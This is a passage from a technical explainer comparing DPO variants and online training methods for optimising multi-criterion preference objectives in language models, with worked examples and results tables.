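In the three-criterion example, labels sampled on the first criterion favour the first answer 98.2 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 4. The other two criteria contribute (−1 − 1)/3 = −0.67 to the weighted sum, and this contribution is subtracted from βh. The loss is therefore lowest when (βh + 0.67) × 3 = 4, so βh = 0.67, the average lead. Labels sampled on the second criterion favour the first answer only 26.9 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of −1, and the other two criteria contribute (4 − 1)/3 = 1. The loss is then lowest when (βh − 1) × 3 = −1, which again gives βh = 0.67.

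MODPO therefore has the same ideal optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The reward difference on one criterion comes from the labels, the differences on the others come from reward models, and the loss adds them before converting anything into a probability. Zhou and colleagues point out that even random labels would work when no comparisons exist. Such labels act as a dummy criterion with no difference between answers, so the policy fits the reward models' weighted sum.

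The argument depends on sampled labels. With hard labels, the subtracted part only shifts the loss, like the offset described earlier. Hard labels on the first criterion would then push the policy towards the first answer without limit, and hard labels on the second would push it towards the second answer in the same way.

The original experiments compared MODPO with reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, training a separate model for each of several weightings. One task used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the experiments used two existing reward models in place of the true preferences, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can become harmless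 by refusing. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On a second task, answering questions from reference text, MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0.

On the safety task, MODPO also beat a weighted sum of two DPO losses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once is harder than learning from one at a time. The two methods also have different targets, so the weighted losses might have done worse even with perfect training.

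### Averaging whole rankings

*Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs with the full group of answers to a prompt. Each criterion defines a probability distribution over the group, for instance with each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The method averages these distributions using weights λ and trains the policy's implicit rewards to reproduce the average. This keeps information about how far apart the scores are, which hard labels discard.

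However, the listwise target still averages across criteria after converting scores into probabilities. With two answers, this is the same average of win probabilities as before, so the three-criterion example again gives +0.03. With more answers, averaging tends to favour answers that do very well on one criterion, while the weighted sum multiplies the criteria's factors and so penalises an answer that does badly on any of them. For the four apple-tree answers at equal weights and β = 0.1, the listwise target gives B 18 per cent of the probability, compared with 27 per cent under the intended objective.

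The paper's main attraction is its claim that users can change λ after training. The method draws λ at random for each prompt during training, but the policy in the published loss depends only on the prompt. A policy that does not receive λ can at best fit its average value, so changing λ later would have no effect unless the developer gave λ to the model, for instance as part of the prompt. The planned tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen use mainly knowledge and reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, which are weak tests of whether the weights steer the model. The abstract describes the method as equal to DPO on fixed objectives.

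### Looking for a direction that helps every criterion

Other researchers keep one DPO loss per criterion but change how training combines them. At each step, each loss's gradient shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce that loss fastest. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and the best step was (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for accuracy. Averaging the two steps gives (1.5, 1), which would increase the accuracy loss. Weighting them 0.2 and 0.8 instead gives (0, 1), which reduces both losses at the same rate.

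The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such weights at every step by computing the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A known weakness is that it gives a large weight to a criterion with a small gradient, even if the gradient is small because the model has almost finished learning that criterion. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by its criterion's loss before computing the weights, then applies the weights to the original gradients. A criterion with a high loss and a small gradient gets more weight, because the model probably still has a lot to learn about it.

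No choice of weights can resolve a direct conflict over one pair. If helpfulness favours A over C and accuracy favours C over A, any change in the relative probability of A and C improves one loss and worsens the other. These methods can help only with conflicts that arise because a network uses the same parameters for many pairs.

MGDA also does not account for the developer's priorities. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RACO, which starts from the gradient of the developer's weighted loss and adds a limited correction towards a direction that also helps the criterion making the least progress. RACO caps each criterion's share of the correction at its stated weight. Without the cap, at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction strongly favoured the less important criterion.

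RACO's convergence theorem shows that wherever training converges, the gradient of the weighted sum of DPO losses is zero. Under ideal conditions, RACO would therefore reach the same average of win probabilities as a plain weighted loss, though its updates along the way would differ. A real network can converge to many different points, or stop training before it converges, so RACO may still produce a different model.

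Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with human labels for quality and automatic labels that always favoured the shorter summary. The two labels conflicted in 60 per cent of the pairs. For each criterion, they measured the average of σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)) on held-out pairs, with y⁺ and y⁻ set by that criterion's labels. When one criterion had a weight of 0.8, a plain weighted loss on Qwen3-4B-Instruct generally improved that criterion and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. The two criteria's values always add up to one on a conflicting pair, so both averages can rise only if the values rise on pairs where the labels agree.

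On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two other methods, one of them the plain weighted loss. When the model being trained was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RACO won 51 to 79 per cent of comparisons, depending on the weights and the other method, but with Gemma3-4B-Instruct it won only 46 to 64 per cent. GPT-5.1 put harmlessness first whatever weights the developer had chosen, so these win rates don't measure how well each model followed the developer's weights.

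The *MGDA-Decoupled* experiments also directly compare summing the scores first with averaging the losses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues formed all six pairs from the four answers to each *UltraFeedback* prompt and trained with β = 0.5. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the best answer in the dataset. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for Gemma-2-2b-it.

| Criterion | Before training | Scores summed, then labelled | Separate labels, losses averaged | MGDA-Decoupled |
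|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.2 |

On three criteria, averaging the losses did better than summing the scores, but by at most 2.2 points. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the two methods were within 1.4 points of each other on every criterion. *UltraFeedback*'s four aspects overlap heavily, so the two methods usually favour the same answer, which makes this dataset a weak test of the difference between them.

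MGDA-Decoupled improved overall quality over the starting model by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. For both models, it beat averaged losses on all four criteria, by at most 1.4 points. The significance tests compared each method only with the starting model, so they don't show that one training method is better than another.

### Training only on pairs where the criteria agree

A developer can also remove the conflicts from the data. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from *UltraFeedback*. They paired the answer that had the highest average score with another answer chosen at random, then labelled each pair on one randomly chosen aspect. They varied how often they used each aspect to create datasets with conflict levels of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

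Their selection method trains a small reward model for each aspect, using Llama-3.2-3B. For every pair, it takes the other aspects' estimated reward differences between the chosen and rejected answers, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. A large positive total means that the chosen answer is also estimated to be better on the other aspects overall. The method keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest totals and trains on them with ordinary DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates (per cent) on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 14.0 before this training.

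| Training data | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, each labelled on one aspect | 21.1 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| The same pairs with a MODPO-style loss | 24.7 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| All pairs, labelled by average score | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Random 30% of pairs | 19.6 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| 30% with most agreement | 26.1 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 30% with most conflict | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

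Whether scores are combined before or after labelling matters much more here than it did for Gemma. At the highest conflict level, labelling by average score beat single-aspect labels by almost 6 points. Each pair had only one noisy label, from a single aspect, whereas Vári-Kakas and colleagues had up to four per pair. The MODPO-style loss, which subtracts the other aspects' estimated differences, closed most of the gap at 30 per cent conflict and did better than average-score labels at the lower levels.

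Selecting for agreement gave the best results and took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for training on every pair. But part of its lead over average-score labels came from a separate correction that stops the small reward models favouring long answers. Without that correction, the selected pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 22.1 to 22.9 per cent, about the same as average-score labels, though they still did better on the unadjusted win rate.

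Zhang and colleagues treat conflicts mainly as errors in the data rather than genuine trade-offs. This is reasonable for four overlapping aspects, because an answer that wins on honesty but loses on everything else may well have a wrong label. It is much less reasonable when the criteria really compete, because only the labels of conflicting pairs depend on the weights.

Helpfulness and accuracy agree on only two of the six pairs of apple-tree answers, A over D and B over D. Training on only those two would teach the model to avoid D but not how to choose between A and B. C, the fully correct answer, would not appear in the training data. The developer's weights would also have no effect.

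The Reddit summaries would have the same problem. Dropping every conflict would discard 60 per cent of the pairs and keep only those in which the better summary was also shorter, so the training data would contain no examples of a longer summary that was worth the extra length.

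## When does DPO recover the intended objective with real models and data?

DPO reaches the intended objective if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the composite score, the pairs cover the answers the policy might give, the policy can represent the best distribution, and training finds that distribution. Hard labels violate the first condition and leave the loss with no minimum. The other three conditions can fail even with correctly sampled labels and unlimited data.

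### A model that cannot fit every comparison

A real network shares its parameters across prompts and answers, so it may be unable to represent the best policy exactly. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Among all the implicit rewards that the network can express, it finds the ones that minimise

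Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL( p ‖ q )

Here n(y₁, y₂) is the number of comparisons between y₁ and y₂ in the data, p is the true probability that y₁ wins, and q is the probability predicted from the implicit rewards. If the network can express the composite scores exactly, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, some predictions must be wrong, and the counts determine which errors add most to the loss.

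Their example has three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, all equally likely under the reference policy. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. Matching the rewards would require both to be more likely than the third answer, but no value of θ achieves this.

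Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first is better by 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. That fits those comparisons well but makes the best answer, the second, the least likely. The table shows the result at β = 1 for several sets of comparisons, all with unlimited, correctly sampled labels.

| Comparisons in the data | First answer (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
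|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First with third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| First with second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Second with third | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best available policy | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

Training only on comparisons of the first answer with the third leaves the policy worse than before. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward would reach the last row, because it measures the reward of the answers the policy gives. Even when the data includes the other two pairs in equal numbers, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction if first-with-third comparisons make up more than about 65 per cent of it.

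Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest would avoid the problem here, because it would compare the second answer with the third. The harmful mix of pairs is more likely when the best kind of answer is rare in the sample, because most pairs then compare a mediocre answer with a bad one.

The pair-selection rule partly determines what DPO optimises. Suppose training can change only how confident the apple-tree model sounds. More confidence makes A more likely and the hesitant C less likely by the same factor, and doesn't affect the weight of B or D. With sampled labels and β = 0.1, training on only the pair A and D produces a policy that gives A 92 per cent of the time and C 0.2 per cent. Training on all six pairs gives A 43 per cent and C 12 per cent. The best available policy under the intended objective gives A 67 per cent and C 3 per cent, so the first rule makes the model too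 confident and the second doesn't make it confident enough.

These examples have one parameter, so they don't show how much a network with billions of parameters loses. They are still a reason to treat the choice of pairs as part of the objective, and to check a trained model's average composite score on fresh answers as well as its loss.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express. Without a restriction, they could absorb the whole reward, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any set of δ values that would change what reinforcement learning does near the reference policy. The penalty multiplies each answer's δ by the gradient of that answer's log-probability and pushes the average of these products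 towards zero.

In the three-answer example, the restriction means that the first and second answers must get the same adjustment. The rewards then split neatly:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first part is an implicit reward that the policy can express, with βθ = −0.5, and the second is the adjustment. Every comparison now fits exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result as long as the comparisons link all three answers. The policy correctly moves towards the second answer. AuxDPO matches reinforcement learning exactly only in the limit of large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, while the best value is about −1.

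The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, either on *UltraFeedback* or on part of the benchmark used for testing. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how well a model ranked a good answer above a bad one, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The table shows how often the trained Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. DPOP is DPO with an added penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy.

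| Method (Llama-3.1-8B, 2025) | Trained on *UltraFeedback* | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's 12-point gain over DPO on the same chat data is large, but it may not come from the mechanism in the theory. Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset usually has far fewer pairs than the network has parameters. The gradients of the training answers are then generally linearly independent, so if AuxDPO enforced its restriction exactly, every adjustment would be zero and the method would reduce to DPO. It instead uses a penalty that tolerates small violations, so the adjustments may help mainly by letting the model fit some pairs only partly. The tests also measure accuracy, not the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

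### Answers missing from the pairs

The DPO loss is computed only on answers in the training pairs, while reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy and applies the KL penalty to them, including answers absent from the pairs.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gave an early demonstration that DPO can raise the probability of answers absent from the training pairs. In a test using a small network with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained for PPO also scored some absent answers too highly, but PPO's explicit KL penalty limited the effect on the trained model.

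*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy. Global coverage means that, for some fixed C, no policy the network could represent makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Reinforcement learning needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that range. Without global coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

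The proof of this result relies on an implicit reward that is close to the true one on average but leads to a bad policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO might never produce that reward. They also show that coverage isn't enough for DPO to succeed. In their three-answer example, the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so C is 3, and DPO still fails.

The way the network generalises determines how training changes the probability of answers that appear in no pair. Suppose the apple-tree model learns only to prefer accuracy from the pair A over D, where A scores 0.30 and D scores 0.20. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(5 × accuracy), C rises from 25 to 81 per cent, while B falls to 14, A to 3 and D to 2. C gains although it was in no pair, because it is by far the most accurate. Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the probability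 of both trained answers can therefore be desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre answers and the network extrapolates to better ones. But A is also more confident than D, and a model that learned to prefer confidence from the same pair would shift probability towards answers that are even more confident and possibly more wrong.

### PEPO

A recent remedy is to train several models and trust only what they agree on. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call their method PEPO, for pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation. It works as follows:

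1. Split the training pairs into a few equal subsets.
2. Train a separate small adapter on each subset, with a slightly shifted DPO loss that makes the estimated reward gaps more cautious.
3. Give each answer a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

If three models assigned an unseen answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.03, its weight would be the lowest of these, 0.02. An answer to which all three assigned 0.10 would get a weight of 0.10. To sample from this distribution exactly, PEPO generates an answer with one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much lower the other models' probabilities are. This is slow when the models disagree, so the main experiments use an approximation that takes the minimum probability for each token.

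The theory behind PEPO uses a measure of how well the data cover a particular policy π. Write μ for the distribution that the answers in the pairs came from. The measure for one prompt is

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / μ(y)

Suppose A, B and C each make up 33 per cent of the apple-tree data and D makes up 1 per cent. C(π) is then about 1.3 for the intended policy at β = 0.1, which rarely gives D, and 100 for a policy that always gives D. Guarantees for DPO depend on the policy with the highest C(π), so they are weaker when a bad answer is rare in the data, even if the intended policy would hardly ever give that answer. PEPO's guarantee depends only on C(π) for the policy the developer wants to match.

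Earlier methods with this kind of guarantee require μ, at least approximately. Developers who train on answers from other companies' models usually can't compute μ. PEPO doesn't need it, but its guarantee covers only policies with a separate entry for every answer. The bound also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so it is too large to be useful for a language model.

The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. The team trained models on *UltraFeedback* and measured win rates against each starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model. PEPO's win rate levelled off instead, using three adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. More adapters hurt the smaller models because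 each adapter then trained on less data.

| Method at its best epoch (2026) | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO, token by token | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χ²PO (a stronger penalty for leaving the reference) | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with an imitation loss | 69.7% | 72.4% |

Training all the adapters takes no more compute than DPO, because each is trained on only its share of the pairs, but generating an answer takes more because it requires the probabilities from every adapter.

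### Does the reference policy have to agree with the labels?

Yang and colleagues state their condition on the reference policy as an inequality. Their theorem says that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise the same objective if and only if every pair satisfies

log[ π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] > −( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ) / β

The reference policy can favour the rejected answer, but only by an amount that the reward difference can overcome. At β = 0.1, the reference policy could make D at most 22 times as likely as A, and C, which trails B by only 0.04, at most 1.5 times as likely as B.

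The inequality holds exactly when the intended policy gives the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues also claim that the methods agree when the inequality holds and disagree when it fails, but their proof makes different assumptions about the labels in the two cases. To show agreement, they argue that the intended policy satisfies the maximum-likelihood condition of the Bradley–Terry model, which is true if the labels are sampled, so that the rejected answer sometimes wins. To show disagreement, they raise the chosen answer's odds slightly above those of the intended policy and calculate that the DPO loss falls, but here they treat the chosen answer as always winning.

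With hard labels, the winner is fixed and the loss has no minimum, so raising the winner's odds lowers the loss whether or not the inequality holds. If labels are sampled instead, the expected loss rises once the odds pass their intended value. For A over D, it rises from 0.681 to 0.686 when the implicit-reward gap widens from the intended 0.31 to 0.51. Neither result depends on the reference policy's odds.

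So with hard labels, DPO's optimum differs from the intended one even when the inequality holds, whereas with sampled labels and the other ideal conditions, the two match even when it fails. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues say in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of the inequality. They also say that DPO's optimum lies at infinite log-odds, which is where it lies with hard labels.

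Yang and colleagues also found that the inequality failed for 45.5 per cent of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, using *UltraFeedback* prompts and ArmoRM scores. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47. Log-odds that large mostly reflect the length and wording of the answers, because an answer's probability is the product of hundreds of word probabilities. The exact text of a longer answer is usually much less probable, even when the model often writes similar answers. A failure rate near one half is what one would expect if the reference odds had little to do with quality.

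Constrained preference optimisation (CPO) subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss to push the chosen answer's probability above the rejected answer's. The margin is γ/π₀(y⁺|x) + γ/π₀(y⁻|x), where γ sets its strength. As written, this would be enormous for answers of ordinary length, because their probabilities are tiny, so the experiments presumably rescale the probabilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1 for DPO, and a win rate of 32.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, against 28.9.

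The difference was much larger when the team deliberately damaged the starting model. They fine-tuned it to imitate the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs with DPO or CPO. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent, and CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent. A developer with a poor starting model may well prefer CPO, even though it optimises a different objective.

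### Why chosen answers can lose probability

NVIDIA saw chosen answers lose probability while training Nemotron-4 with DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. An extreme case appears in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where GPT-2 Medium trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 passes:

| Pass over the data | Log-probability of chosen answers | Log-probability of rejected answers | Gap |
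|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247 | −259 | 12 |
| 100 | −281 | −335 | 54 |
| 1,000 | −308 | −437 | 129 |

Few developers train for nearly so long, but much of the drop came in the first 100 passes.

The chosen answer's probability can fall even when training works as intended. C beats D, but the intended policy at β = 0.1 makes both less likely than the reference policy does, because A and B score higher. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

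Catastrophic cases occurred in very simple experiments, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and each answer was a single word. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

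A language model picks the next word by turning the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and comparing it with a list for each word. A closer match makes the word more likely. A DPO step on two single-word answers pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list. If the two words are similar, most of what their lists share cancels out, and the remaining direction may match some other word's list better than the chosen word's.

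A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how. The first number stands for negativity and the second for mildness, with "No" at (1, 0.2), "Never" at (1.2, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0.8). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1.2), which points towards mildness and slightly away from negativity. Moving the hidden state by that amount raises the log-weight of "Yes" by 1.16 and that of "No" by only 0.04, and lowers that of "Never" by 1.44. If "No" starts at 85 per cent, "Never" at 10 and "Yes" at 5, three such moves take "No" down to 37 per cent and "Yes" up to 63. The DPO loss still falls a long way, because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8.5 to about 720.

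For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Add up the model's hidden states over all the words of the chosen answer to get a vector H⁺, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H⁻. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means the pair contributes more to displacement. Identical answers score zero, and answers with unrelated hidden states score far below zero. Because the hidden states are added rather than averaged, a rejected answer that resembles the chosen one but is longer can score above zero. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden state freely. But on *UltraFeedback* and another preference dataset, the score identified the pairs that caused the most displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

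Similarity in this sense is different from a small score margin. B and C differ by only 0.04 in composite score but could be worded differently. An answer and its corrected copy can be nearly identical in wording but far apart in score. Pairs made by repairing an answer, which Mohsin and colleagues used to isolate single mistakes, may therefore be especially prone to displacement.

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one of their cases, in which Gemma-2B-it refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency before training but complied afterwards. Removing the pairs with the highest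 CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation loss.

Losses with a finite target are also subject to this problem. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement with IPO, and their analysis covers any loss that depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, including the one used for reward distillation. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern, *squeezing*, in which both trained answers become less likely and probability shifts to outputs the model was already confident about.

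Other remedies change the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the imitation loss usually added to DPO is hard to balance. With β = 0.1 and an imitation weight of 1, the imitation term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term, so training can turn into plain imitation. If the weight is too small, the imitation term doesn't stop the decline.

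Cho and colleagues' method, BDPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻|x). If the rejected answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent and λ is 0.5, the mixture never falls below 5 per cent, however unlikely the policy makes that answer. This limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can reduce the loss, and any further reduction has to come from making the chosen answer more likely. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. However, the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the chosen answer, which is not the intended policy either. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with another measure of departure from the reference policy, which also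 changes the objective.

### Conditions and remedies

| Condition | What happens when it fails | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are sampled from the score differences | The loss has no minimum, and the size of each lead is lost | Soft labels or reward distillation |
| The network can express the composite scores | The target depends on how often each pair appears, and expected reward can fall | Balance the comparisons, or use AuxDPO |
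| The pairs cover the answers the policy might give | Absent answers, good or bad, can gain probability | PEPO, or a KL penalty measured on fresh samples |
| The reference policy does not strongly favour the rejected answer | The optimum still matches the intended one under sampled labels, but the rejected answer stays more likely | A better starting model or a lower β; CPO, which changes the objective |
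| Training widens the gap without moving probability to worse answers | The chosen answer loses probability, sometimes to answers with the opposite meaning | Remove pairs with high CHES scores; add an imitation loss or use BDPO, both of which change the objective |

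## Do fresh pairs or reinforcement learning get closer to the composite?

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the pairs built beforehand. But a developer can compute the composite score for any new answer, so they can keep sampling and scoring answers during training. They can then build fresh pairs from the scores or optimise the scores directly with reinforcement learning.

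### Four training loops

| Loop | Answers compared | How current they are | Are score sizes used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | From the starting model or other models | Sampled before training | Only with soft labels or distillation |
| Rounds (iterative DPO) | From the latest model, resampled each round | Up to one round old | Only with soft labels or distillation |
| Continuous pairs (online DPO) | Usually two per prompt from the model in training | Current | Only with soft labels or distillation |
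| Reinforcement learning | Usually several per prompt from the model in training | Current | Yes |

Comparisons in 2024, such as *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, mainly compared DPO on fixed pairs with PPO. Switching between these methods changes both how recently the answers were generated and whether training uses the size of the scores.

The first three loops differ only in how often the developer updates the model that writes the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the range between them *semi-online* DPO, where that model copies the trained model's parameters every s steps. At s = 1 the pairs always come from the current model, and a very large s amounts to using fixed pairs. DPO can work at any s because its loss is defined for any two answers, regardless of their source. GRPO is designed for answers from the current model,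 and its behaviour on older ones is poorly understood.

Training in rounds often changes the reference policy too. In the version that Sun and colleagues tested at NVIDIA, the model from each round becomes the reference policy for the next. If every round reached its ideal policy, each would multiply the answer probabilities by exp(s/β) again, where s is now the composite score. After k rounds the policy would be

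π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( k · s(x, y) / β )

which is the result of a single round with β divided by k. At β = 0.1, the apple-tree policy would give A 58 per cent of the time after one round, 81 after two and 92 after three. A developer who wants the original KL penalty to hold throughout should keep the original reference policy or raise β to compensate. Sun and colleagues argue that rounds are safer than one run with a small β because the developer can check each new reference policy. That may make training more reliable, but the ideal endpoint is the same.

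### Why it matters which answers appear in the pairs

In Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, a policy trained with DPO on fixed pairs that appeared equally often gave the best answer 48 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the best available policy.

If each pair instead contains two fresh draws from the current policy, still with sampled labels and β = 1, the best answer appears in more pairs as it becomes more likely. Training then puts more weight on fitting those comparisons, and the policy settles at a 63 per cent probability of giving the best answer. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is 1.152, compared with 1.11 for the fixed pairs and 1.154 for the best available policy. Fresh sampling closes nearly all of the gap in this example. A small gap remains because DPO fits win probabilities, while the intended objective averages rewards.

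*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs another case, with a single parameter limited to values between −4 and 4. DPO on fixed pairs leaves the parameter between 0 and 2, and reinforcement learning from human feedback reaches the same policy. Training on fresh pairs moves the parameter to 4, which gives a higher true reward. Such examples prove that fresh pairs can help, but they don't show how often this happens.

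### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

Most comparisons of training methods use a benchmark whose judge differs from the one that labelled the pairs. In 2025, Sun and colleagues avoided this mismatch by treating one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge and using it to score both the training answers and the trained models' answers. A composite score is likewise the true judge when the question is how well training optimises it.

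The team fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 answers from a stronger model. For each of 120,000 other chat prompts, they then sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model and paired the highest-scored answer with a random other one. The table shows results on 1,024 held-out prompts, with win rates measured against the fine-tuned starting model.

| Training method | Answers per prompt in the loss | 8B reward | 8B win rate | 70B reward | 70B win rate |
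|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 5.284 | 50% | 5.469 | 50% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 2 | 5.503 | 70.5% | 5.805 | 81.7% |
| Soft labels, fixed answers | 2 | 5.496 | 69.1% | 5.774 | 78.7% |
| Soft labels, fixed answers | 4 | 5.525 | 70.2% | 5.788 | 77.1% |
| Squared error, fixed answers | 4 | 5.445 | 60.1% | 5.740 | 76.1% |
| Soft labels, fresh answers | 4 | 5.660 | 78.6% | 5.916 | 85.7% |
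| Squared error, fresh answers | 4 | 5.617 | 77.9% | 5.796 | 78.5% |

The soft-label loss extends NVIDIA's reward-aware loss to more than two answers. It converts the judge's scores for a group of answers into probabilities that add up to 1, does the same with the model's implicit rewards, and trains the model so that the second set of probabilities matches the first.

The last row is a reinforcement learning algorithm. Squared error on score differences is reward distillation, and Sun and colleagues prove that applying it to fresh answers gives the same updates as RLOO. RLOO raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how its reward, minus the KL penalty, compares with the average for the other answers in the group.

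Including four answers per prompt in the loss instead of two made little difference. Fresh answers helped in all four like-for-like comparisons. The 70B runs with fresh answers also used at most 16,000 prompts, 13 per cent of those available to the fixed-answer runs.

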